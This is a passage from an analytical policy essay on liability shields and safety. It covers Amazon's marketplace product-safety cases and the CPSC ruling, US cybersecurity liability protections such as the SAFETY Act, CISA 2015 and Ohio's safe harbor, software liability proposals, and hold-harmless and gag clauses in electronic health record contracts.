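In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported finding 4,152 items on Amazon that federal agencies had declared unsafe or banned, or that had deceptive labels (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Finalist*). The newspaper found that 46% of the listings were for goods shipping from Amazon's own warehouses. Amazon removed or reworded 57% of the listings after the newspaper asked about them. Within two weeks at least 130 items with the same problems had reappeared.

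About 90% of the total consisted of toys whose listings lacked a choking warning that Target's website displayed, and electronics with safety certification that was false or impossible to verify. Some of those products may have been safe. The reporters were also looking for violations among hundreds of millions of items, so the count doesn't show what share of products were dangerous. Amazon said it had blocked three billion suspect items in 2018, and Trusted Reviews reported that the company claimed to have spent over $400 million protecting its store.

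Laboratory tests are better evidence of danger. The Journal had ten children's products tested, and four failed. Washington State tested 41 school supplies from Amazon and found illegal levels of lead or cadmium in 35. Amazon then ran its own tests on 45 items in a warehouse and found hazardous levels in four. These samples are too small and too selective to give an overall failure rate. Consumer groups in Europe reported in 2020 that 165 of 250 products from several marketplaces, including Amazon, had failed safety tests, but that sample wasn't random either.

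In 2013, some Amazon employees began scanning randomly chosen products in its warehouses for lead. About 10% failed, according to a person familiar with the tests. Amazon destroyed or removed the failed products, but senior staff decided against wider testing because they feared it would be unmanageable across the whole marketplace. Amazon declined to comment. If the account is right, the company made this decision after finding a serious hazard and a way to detect it.

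It is harder to show that the shield caused this. Walmart required laboratory tests for everything on its shelves, where it was strictly liable in many states, while Amazon did not test third-party goods for safety. But Walmart also vetted the sellers on its online marketplace and turned most of them away, although courts had given that marketplace the same protection as Amazon's. Discount stores in the Washington tests also had about as many contaminated school supplies as Amazon, even though they faced ordinary liability as retailers, so liability alone doesn't guarantee safe goods.

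### The Commission's case

Regulators could in principle fill the gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order manufacturers, distributors and retailers to recall dangerous products, but not companies that only store and transport them. In July 2021 it brought a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 products that Amazon had stored and shipped for third-party sellers. They were carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

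Amazon didn't dispute the hazards. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) says the company promptly stopped the sales, told all 376,009 buyers to dispose of the products and refunded them all. Amazon called this response "100% effective" and argued that it was only a logistics provider.

In July 2024 the CPSC unanimously disagreed, finding that Amazon was a distributor and that its response had been inadequate. Amazon had told buyers of "potential" safety issues and credited them whether or not they threw the product away. People who had received a detector as a gift or bought it second-hand got no message. The Commission seems right that this response was inadequate, because a 100% refund rate doesn't show how many faulty detectors are still on people's walls. In January 2025 it ordered Amazon to notify buyers and the public and to pay refunds to people who destroyed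 the products.

Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order. On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed the challenge. Amazon said it had already carried out many of the remedies and was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

The ruling strengthens the Commission's power over goods that Amazon ships for others. But a recall doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt. The Commission also took more than five years to establish its authority over three types of product, so regulation looks like a slow substitute for liability.

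### What changed after Amazon began to lose

In August 2021 Amazon announced that it would pay valid claims of up to $1,000 for injuries or property damage caused by third-party products, at no cost to the seller. Amazon said that claims below $1,000 made up more than 80% of cases, and that it might pay larger claims if a seller didn't respond or rejected a claim Amazon thought valid. Bolger's injuries would have cost far more than $1,000, so she would have had to rely on Amazon's discretion or go to court.

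Amazon also tightened its insurance rules, requiring sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry at least $1 million of liability cover. The judges in both Bolger and Oberdorf had already mentioned an insurance requirement, and sellers' policies had to cover Amazon as well.

The offer came a year after Bolger, about three months after the California hoverboard ruling, and less than four weeks after the Commission brought its case. Legal pressure was therefore probably a cause, though the timing doesn't show whether it came from the court rulings, the Commission's case, or both. Amazon may also have wanted to settle small claims cheaply and reassure customers.

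The timing is much weaker evidence that the rulings made products safer. Amazon had begun requiring safety certification from new sellers of replacement batteries before the Bolger decision, so the requirement can't have been a response to it. That requirement might have kept Lenoge's battery off the site. In late 2015, after news reports of fires, Amazon had also pulled hoverboards from sale and warned buyers. Pending lawsuits may have encouraged both steps, but so may bad publicity and the wish to keep customers.

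In 2019 Amazon left unchanged the listings that the Journal had questioned for claiming certification from UL, a safety-testing company. But by July 2026 Amazon and UL had won a court order against five makers of electric bikes and scooters over false claims of UL certification, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Amazon and UL win suit over false UL certifications* (2026). Amazon may have become more careful, but UL had its own reasons to sue under trademark law.

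Comparing California with Texas wouldn't show whether liability makes products safer, because Amazon offers largely the same products in both states. One state's rule might even change safety everywhere. Suppose 50,000 batteries will cause one injury costing $500,000, which a $40,000 test would prevent. If only Californians, roughly 12% of Americans, could collect from Amazon, it would still expect to pay $60,000, so testing would be cheaper. The test would also protect buyers in Texas.

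### Whether customer trust is enough

Amazon has an incentive to protect its reputation because customers like Bolger often think they are buying from Amazon itself. In 2019 its consumer chief, Jeff Wilke, said the company might need to spend billions of dollars policing products to keep customers' trust.

But Amazon's need for customers' trust protects them only from dangers they eventually notice and blame on Amazon. One mother bought her toddler a toy xylophone from a listing that promised "nontoxic material". It contained nearly four times the legal limit of lead, and she found out only because the Journal had tested the same set. If the battery injury in the example cost Amazon 5% of the harm in lost business, Amazon would lose $25,000, so it wouldn't pay $40,000 for the test. It would also earn about $243,500 in fees at Bolger's rate.

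The original seller may have even less reason to take care, because it may be judgment-proof. A seller with only $20,000 won't spend $40,000 to prevent a $500,000 injury. It may also expect to avoid liability by closing its account and opening another.

Even when the seller can be found, a victim's family may not be compensated. Albert Stokes died in a motorcycle crash in 2014 when his helmet came off. Amazon had listed the helmet as meeting federal standards, but it did not. A court ordered the small company behind it to pay his family $1.9 million, but the family told The Wall Street Journal that they had received nothing. Amazon settled for $5,000 without admitting liability.

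Since June 2023, the federal INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers. This should make it harder for sellers to vanish as The Furry Gang did, but a verified seller can still be insolvent or abroad. Compulsory insurance does more, because an insurer can pay when the seller can't. But Amazon's threshold leaves out the smallest sellers, who may be the least able to pay.

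Strict liability for marketplaces would deal with both problems, but it has drawbacks. Amazon told the court in Bolger that it would amount to a tax on millions of honest sellers to insure against isolated injuries. If Amazon can't tell safe sellers from dangerous ones, it will charge both for the risk, and some safe small sellers may leave. If it can, higher fees for risky goods are an advantage. In the example, the untested batteries do an average of $10 of harm each, so a price of $12.30 is far below their full cost. Testing would add only 80 cents.

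The European Union makes online marketplaces liable for defective products in some cases. The directive that treats software as a product also lets victims claim from a marketplace if it appeared to be the supplier and doesn't identify a responsible firm in the EU within a month of being asked. A company that stores and ships the goods can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there. The first rule gives marketplaces a reason to know who their sellers are. But a marketplace that names a responsible firm in time can escape liability under that rule even if the firm has no money.

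## Cybersecurity protection tied to standards and information sharing

Companies that guard against terrorists and hackers got their liability protection from legislators, who attached conditions, whereas Amazon won its protection mostly in court. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security must approve a security product before its seller gets any protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that pass on warnings about cyberattacks. Several states, beginning with Ohio in 2018, protect companies that follow a recognised security standard.

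### Approval before an attack

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, makers of security equipment worried that a single failure could bankrupt them. A company that sold a few million dollars' worth of bomb detectors might face billions in claims if one missed a bomb. Congress responded by passing the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act (SAFETY Act) as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In its rules for the program, DHS (2006) describes the Act as a tool to expand the creation and use of anti-terrorism technology.

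A seller can apply for two levels of approval, designation and certification. Designation caps what the seller can owe after a terrorist attack at the amount of liability insurance that DHS requires it to carry. DHS can't require more insurance than the seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. Certification is for technology that has consistently proven effective, and JD Supra's *A Shield From Cyber Liability* describes the review as exhaustive. Certification adds a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. According to JD Supra's *Background on the SAFETY Act*, a victim can overcome the presumption only by showing that the application involved fraud or wilful misconduct, or that the claim has nothing to do with the approved product.

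Suppose DHS requires a detector company to carry $50 million of insurance, and a missed bomb would do $2 billion of harm. A better sensor would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a missed bomb by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so it's worth buying. But it would reduce expected claims by only $50,000, and the insurer pays those. The company has little reason to buy the sensor unless DHS or the insurer requires it, so safety depends heavily on how well DHS reviews the product.

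The cap weakens a small company's incentives less than one would expect from these figures. A firm worth $50 million could not have paid $2 billion, so even without the cap it would not have covered most of the harm. The compulsory insurance may even let victims collect more than they otherwise would. The cap weakens a large defence contractor's incentives more, because the contractor could have paid much more than the capped amount.

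DHS had made 240 SAFETY Act awards by the end of 2008, 65 of them that year, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). The trade publication HSToday reports that the total passed 1,000 in the program's first 15 years and calls this a testament to its success. DHS approved another 75 technologies in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. Applying for Designation is fairly cheap, at an estimated 80 hours or about $8,000 of staff time per application, according to DHS's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act*. DHS expects around 130 of these applications a year.

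These counts show that companies want the protection, but not that the Act improved security. Some recipients would have needed security anyway. For example, DHS's *Approved Technologies* includes the security program at Petco Park, San Diego's baseball stadium, which would presumably search bags even without the Act.

Security software has been a small part of the program. In 2015 FireEye, whose products detect attacks on computer networks, became the first company to win Certification for purely cyber products (The Hill, *DHS certifies first cyber products under SAFETY Act*). That July the lawyer Brian Finch (2015) asked Congress to state plainly that the Act covers cybersecurity. He told Dark Reading that companies had mostly underused the Act for cybersecurity (*DHS anti-terrorism program could provide cyberattack liability protection*). He thought it would help more after a cyberattack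 that killed people or damaged property than after a theft of credit card numbers.

One reason for the low uptake is that the protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an attack was an act of terrorism, and most hacking is ordinary crime. Another is that the Act adds less to the protection software vendors already have, because their customers accept licences that limit the vendor's liability. A company that makes bomb detectors has no such agreement with the victims of a bombing.

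Nobody knows how well the protection would hold up in court. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people at a concert below. The concert's security contractor had SAFETY Act Certification. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, asking judges to declare that the Act barred their claims. DHS had not found that the shooting was an act of terrorism. MGM settled for $800 million, and no court decided whether the Act applied.

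### Protection for sharing warnings

Hackers who attack one bank often use the same web addresses and malicious code against the next. If the first bank passes on these details, known as threat indicators, the second can block the attack. Companies told Congress that they hesitated to share because customers might sue over privacy, cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law, and regulators might use the information against them. Companies had raised similar fears about sharing information on Y2K repairs, and Congress addressed those fears in 1998.

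The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the business campaign for the 2015 act, with strong support from banks. Apple, Dropbox and privacy groups opposed it because they feared personal data would flow to the government. Senator Ron Wyden, a co-author of Section 230, voted against it.

Sharing cyber threat information may have carried less legal risk than supporters of the liability shield suggested. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

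Under the act, a company can't be sued for monitoring its own networks or sharing threat indicators if it follows the act's rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. The act also provides an antitrust exemption and keeps shared information out of public disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). But the shield protects only the monitoring and sharing. Customers can still sue a bank whose poor security let hackers in, so the bank still has its main legal reason to be careful.

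In 2016 DHS set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes cyber threat indicators between participants' computers in real time. The department's inspector general has reviewed the service several times. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The indicator count includes defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

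| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The legal protection stayed the same throughout these years, so it can't explain the changes. The inspector general found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that runs the service, had done too little to recruit participants.

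The number of indicators depended heavily on a few contributors. A federal agency that had supplied about nine million of them stopped in 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* says the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data into the service. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the one for federal agencies.

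Even a large number of indicators may not be very useful, because of problems that legal protection for companies does not solve. In an earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, the inspector general found that the quality of the indicators was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes other obstacles: some agencies were reluctant to pass on what they received, secret information was hard to move onto unclassified systems, and the service sent everyone the same feed.

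The service costs about $1 million a month to run, which in 2024 came to roughly $114,000 for each of its 105 participants, including federal agencies. The cost per organization reached may be lower, because some participants are industry groups that can pass warnings on to their members. The 10 participants that answered the inspector general's questions found the service useful, but 125 others didn't reply.

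The figures also leave out most other sharing. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, and listed other channels such as email, websites, briefings and separate services for banks and energy companies. The DHS figures don't count direct sharing between companies either, though the act protects it. Total sharing may therefore have grown while participation in this service fell.

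Still, removing legal risk wasn't enough to make many companies join, and incentives help explain why. Suppose preparing an indicator costs a bank $500 in staff time and $200 in expected legal costs. Sharing it would save other companies $10,000 but bring the bank only $50. Immunity cuts the bank's cost from $700 to $500, still ten times the $50 it gains, so the bank would do better to receive other companies' warnings and send none.

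A security company, by contrast, collects and distributes warnings as part of its business. That may be why one security platform could supply most of the indicators in 2024.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November and let it lapse again briefly at the end of January. On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed a renewal that lasted until September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Mondaq, *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what*). Another stopgap then moved the deadline to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

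The longer-term renewal has wide support but is stuck in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version has one, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

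The lapses might have shown whether the shield was necessary. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without it, companies might share less and the market for some cybersecurity services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

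This is weak evidence against the shield, because it is one person's impression and companies could reasonably have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it did. A permanent repeal might have a larger effect, but the episode gives little support to the claim that sharing depends on the act.

Congress also passed a law in 2022 that requires companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could consider requiring some companies to share threat indicators too. This would address the bank's incentive problem directly, though companies might respond by sending large amounts of useless data.

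### Ohio's defense for companies that follow a standard

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 protects companies that are sued after losing personal data. The victims typically allege that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company can defeat such a tort claim by proving that it followed a recognised security framework. Choi notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that Ohio relied mainly on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The law also accepts other frameworks, including the federal security rules that hospitals and banks must already follow.

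To use this affirmative defense, the company must prove that it had a written security program, that the program reasonably conformed to one of the listed frameworks, and that it followed the program. The law takes account of the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of the data. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. The defense does not apply to contract claims.

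A written policy that nobody follows doesn't qualify, so companies can't buy immunity with paperwork alone. Other states have made the protection narrower, broader or easier to earn:

| State and year | What the company gets | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | A defense to claims over poor security, and in some cases over a poor response | A recognised framework or reasonable program; no defense if the company knew of the threat and failed to act in reasonable time |
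| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | A recognised framework, and no gross negligence |
| Iowa, 2023 | A defense similar to Ohio's | A recognised framework, with a test based on how much the company spends |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Protection from class actions | None, unless the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Requirements that rise with size; the smallest need little more than password rules and staff training |

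Utah's exception is good because it removes protection once a company knows about the danger, when it can often prevent harm cheaply. The Zeran ruling, by contrast, protected websites even after a complaint. Connecticut's version harms victims the least, since they can still recover their losses. Iowa's test compares the cost of a company's security program with the loss a breach would be expected to cause, but a company can spend a lot on bad security.

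Tennessee's law doesn't require companies to meet a standard. A company there can be careless and still avoid a class action, which is often the only practical way to sue when each victim has lost only $50. In 2024 Florida's legislature passed a bill that would have protected companies that substantially complied with a standard. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, partly out of concern that it might make consumers' data less secure.

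Ohio's defense does not seem to have decided any reported court case. No published study seems to have examined how many companies adopted a framework because of these laws, or whether breaches became less common. Such a study would be difficult because a company that operates nationally usually has one security program for all its customers, and companies that adopt a framework were probably more careful to begin with.

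The defense may be worth too little to change what large companies do. Suppose a national retailer has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would bring $10 million in claims. Ohioans are about 3.5% of Americans, so Ohio's law might save the retailer $350,000 after a breach, or $17,500 a year on average. It wouldn't adopt a $500,000 security program for that. A local business whose customers all live in Ohio has more to gain.

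The retailer could also use the same evidence without the statute, because following a respected framework is already a good argument that a company took reasonable care. Ohio's law was supposed to add certainty, but a court still has to decide whether the program "reasonably conforms" to a framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework mostly lists goals and lets companies choose how to reach them. Choi doubts that NIST standards offer a "quick-fix solution" to software liability.

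### Dempsey's floor and safe harbor

Ohio's law protects companies that hold data, whereas the Biden administration's 2023 strategy proposed a safe harbor for companies that write software. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley, set out how such a safe harbor might work and considered warranty, negligence, product liability and certification as possible starting points. According to a summary in Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), all four raise the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?"

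Dempsey proposes treating flaws differently according to how easily the vendor could have avoided them. Some are so well known that no competent vendor should ship them, such as a default password that is identical in every copy of a program. A vendor would be liable for these even if it had followed an excellent development process. Regulators would base this "floor" on flaws that attackers commonly exploit, according to Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*.

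Other flaws are so obscure that even a careful vendor might miss them. For these, a vendor that had followed good development practices could use a safe harbor. Courts would judge flaws that are neither notorious nor obscure much as they judge defects in other products.

The proposal sensibly relies on what courts can observe. An expert can find a default password by examining the program, without reading the vendor's internal records. But a court can learn little from the program about whether an obscure flaw came from carelessness, so it has to look at how the vendor worked.

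Attackers keep using old flaws, so it is a smaller problem for the floor than it seems if a list of this kind goes out of date. Security researchers described SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through a web form, in 1998. In 2023 criminals used it against the file-transfer program MOVEit and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. An old list would have included that flaw. It would miss new kinds of flaw, but a court could still consider those under the ordinary rules.

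An outdated safe harbor does more damage because it protects vendors for following practices that no longer work. NIST revised its Cybersecurity Framework in 2018 and again in 2024, but attackers can change their methods much faster. The business groups that Starks quotes say AI systems can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed". If vendors can use the same systems to check their own code, a flaw that counted as obscure in 2024 might be easy to find in 2026, and the safe harbor would then have to require vendors to look for it.

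Another objection is that a company can meet a standard on paper and still be careless. Target passed a payment-card security assessment in September 2013. Two months later, hackers began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its shops. Target's detection software, made by FireEye, raised alarms, but staff didn't act on them in time.

Dempsey's floor partly meets this objection because no certificate would excuse a flaw on the list. The objection applies more strongly to the safe harbor. Tschider proposes a different safe harbor, based on private certification under established schemes that the government approves. Courts would not have to judge each company's methods, but auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they inspect, and Target had passed its assessment.

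A more basic problem with protecting vendors for following a process is that there is little public evidence about which development methods are associated with lower risk, let alone cause it (Woods 2024, *Software Liability and Insurance*). A legislature could therefore require expensive steps that achieve nothing. Woods thinks insurers' private claims data could help provide that evidence. Until someone publishes better evidence, a narrow safe harbor is safer than a broad one because it would excuse fewer flaws if the legislature chose the wrong process.

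*Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner, 2024) rejects tort liability altogether and proposes that vendors disclose how they develop software. Lipner helped create the mandatory security steps that Microsoft adopted in 2004, and so saw a large vendor improve without being sued. But disclosure works only if buyers understand it and can switch to another vendor. The federal government can make security a condition of purchase, while a small business that needs Windows has much less choice.

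Musser's objection to rules about exploitable flaws also applies to Dempsey's floor, which wouldn't have covered CrowdStrike's faulty update. Musser also thinks scholars have spent too much effort defining reasonable development and too little deciding whom a developer should owe a duty to.

A safe harbor also gives software vendors little reason to change how they write software if their contracts already cap their liability at a low amount. Woods describes an insurer that covered a customer's losses from a ransomware attack and then tried to recover about $2.4 million from the customer's file-transfer vendor, Accellion. Accellion replied that its contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, around $42,000. The insurer and Accellion settled without any payment. For Dempsey's plan to work, Congress would first need to override such licence terms.

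## Electronic health records and contracts that shift blame to hospitals

Accellion's contract left its customer with a financial loss, but a fault in the software that hospitals use to prescribe drugs can injure or kill a patient. Although a disclaimer generally wouldn't stop the patient from suing the vendor, the vendor can make the hospital promise to pay if the patient sues.

Electronic health records are also a useful case because researchers have tested them repeatedly in working hospitals since 2009. Few other kinds of software have a comparable public record on their safety.

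### Hold-harmless clauses

Koppel and Kreda (2009), in *Health care information technology vendors' “hold harmless” clause*, drew doctors' attention to clauses in which the hospital agrees that the vendor won't bear the cost when a patient is hurt. Such a clause could apply even if the software was at fault and the hospital had followed the vendor's instructions.

One fault they describe is software that confuses pounds with kilograms when it calculates a dose from a patient's weight. A patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms) could get the dose for someone who weighs 154 kilograms, which is 2.2 times the correct dose. Suppose the overdose does $2 million of harm and a court finds the vendor 70% responsible. Without the clause, the vendor pays $1.4 million and the hospital $600,000. With it, the hospital pays the full $2 million. Suppose also that the fault has a 10% chance of causing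 such an injury and that a $50,000 check would find it. Without the clause, the check saves the vendor an expected $140,000 in damages. With it, the check saves the vendor nothing, and the hospital, which has a strong reason to prevent the overdose, can't rewrite the code.

Vendors justified these terms with the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which comes from the law on prescription drugs. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who know each patient and decide what to prescribe. Vendors argued that they don't practise medicine either, and that the trained clinicians who use their software to treat patients should catch its mistakes.

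Clinicians sometimes catch software errors. According to Penn Medicine, where Koppel worked, a trauma team noticed that a program was miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls. But another program wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies, and doctors can't easily notice that a warning is missing. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because a drug company has to tell doctors about the dangers it knows of, and the learned intermediary doctrine doesn't excuse a contaminated batch. Koppel and Kreda accepted that a vendor shouldn't be responsible when staff misuse the software or when nobody could have foreseen the relevant medical facts.

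A task force of the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, concluded that hold-harmless clauses were unethical, CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reported. Goodman, Berner and colleagues wrote the task force's report, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*. Their group included Koppel, a critic of the vendors, and employees of two vendors, GE Healthcare and Siemens.

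A reply on The Health Care Blog argued that the vendor's draft contract is only an opening bid. The argument has some merit, because a hospital spending millions of dollars has lawyers, unlike someone buying a program in a shop, and it might sensibly accept the risk in return for a lower price. But the hospital cannot judge whether the price is low enough without knowing how often the software goes wrong, and other terms in the same contracts made that hard to find out.

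### Restrictions on reporting faults

Koppel and Kreda found that most contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems with the software, even to other hospitals that used it. A hospital that discovered the mix-up between pounds and kilograms might therefore have been unable to warn others.

In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts that hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida had signed with six of the biggest electronic health record vendors. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The sample was small, but these were large public buyers, which ought to have had as much bargaining power as any other customer.

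These gag clauses may have harmed safety more than the hold-harmless clauses did, because they also weakened pressure from customers. The licence terms that banned criticism of a product had a similar effect.

### What Congress did in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, restricted gag clauses. It also removed several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a medical device, which put them outside the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) counts five excluded categories, including electronic health records.

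Technology companies had sought the exclusion for more than three years. IBM wanted to sell Watson, its question-answering system, to help doctors diagnose disease, and it told Congress that Watson wasn't a device like a pacemaker and shouldn't need lengthy clinical trials. The Star Tribune's *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015) quotes the geneticist Eric Topol, who had used Watson and saw less need for regulation because doctors make the final diagnosis. Vendors had already argued that a clinician stands between the software and the patient, and that argument was now directed at a regulator. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist, thought such tools should go through clinical trials like other devices.

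IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, though it said only a fraction went on health software, according to Fierce Healthcare. In February 2016 IBM, the health-records vendors athenahealth and McKesson, and others wrote to the leaders of the Senate health committee in support of an earlier bill, the MEDTECH Act. In the letter, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Companies Push for Passage of MEDTECH Act* (2016), they argued that confusion over which products the agency might regulate was holding back useful technology. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Health IT Now Coalition* shows that this coalition, which included athenahealth and McKesson, lobbied on both bills.

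An injured patient can still sue despite the exclusion, so it isn't a liability shield. But regulation can substitute for lawsuits, and Congress limited the regulator's role while leaving hospitals free to take on the vendor's share of the damages by contract. The exclusion probably reduced oversight only slightly, since the law largely matched the agency's existing policy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*.

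IBM didn't get everything it wanted, because Congress attached conditions to the exclusion for decision-support software, which advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. The agency explains them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced on 29 January. The later version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out four conditions. The software must:

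- not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings;
- display or analyse medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing it;
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can qualify. The agency also says it won't enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Commissioner Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

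The agency still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours falls under the device rules, but one that estimates a patient's long-term risk from ordinary records can avoid them. The agency draws this line because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when they have no time to check it. This bias is also a good objection to the hold-harmless clauses, since a doctor in a busy emergency department may be a poor safeguard against faulty software.

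### The limits on gag clauses

The other part of the Cures Act works through a federal program that certifies health records software, run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). A vendor must meet the program's conditions to take part. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains the condition on gag clauses.

A vendor can't restrict what anyone reports to government agencies and certain other organisations about injuries, unsafe conditions or security threats, even if the reports contain confidential information. It also generally can't stop users from publicly discussing the software's security and usability or their experience of it. It may still protect its intellectual property and limit screenshots to those needed to explain a problem. New contracts have had to leave out the banned terms since June 2020, though ONC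 didn't enforce this until April 2021. Vendors with older contracts had to tell customers every year that they wouldn't enforce those terms.

This rule is sensible because it lets hospitals warn one another about dangerous faults without a court having to decide who was to blame. But it covers only certified products, and ONC's *Conditions & Maintenance of Certification* doesn't ban hold-harmless clauses, so Congress has left vendors free to make hospitals pay for those faults.

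In October 2026 ONC loosened the certification program, dropping 14 technical requirements and revising seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). When the agency proposed the rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* didn't list the restrictions on gag clauses among the conditions to be changed. But ONC did remove the requirement for "model cards", which describe AI decision tools (Pennic 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The removal is hard to reconcile with the argument that a clinician stands between the software and the patient, because a doctor needs this sort of information to judge whether to trust a tool. The Food and Drug Administration still recommends that vendors supply it if they want to stay outside the device rules.

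### Testing hospitals with imaginary patients

The best evidence on safety comes from a test conducted by the Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

A hospital enters a set of fictional patients into its records system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them, including some that would be dangerous, and records whether the system gives a warning or blocks the order. Experts based almost all the dangerous orders on real cases in which patients had been injured or killed. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't score well by having its system flag every order. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system catches.

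| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as kidney function and age | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In 2018 the average hospital's system therefore missed about a third of the dangerous orders. The national figure may have been higher, because hospitals that volunteer for a safety test probably care more about safety than those that don't. The number of hospitals taking the test also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the two averages describe very different groups.

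A higher score probably does mean safer care, but it's hard to say how much safer. An earlier study found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every five-point increase in a hospital's score. If higher scores caused the whole difference, the improvement between 2009 and 2018 would have prevented nearly three quarters of such injuries, which is difficult to believe. Hospitals with good scores are probably careful in other ways too.

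Average scores ranged from 53.4% for one vendor's customers to 67.4% for another's, but the choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation between hospitals. Each of the nine leading products had at least one customer with a perfect score. The same product could therefore perform very well or badly, depending on how a hospital had set it up.

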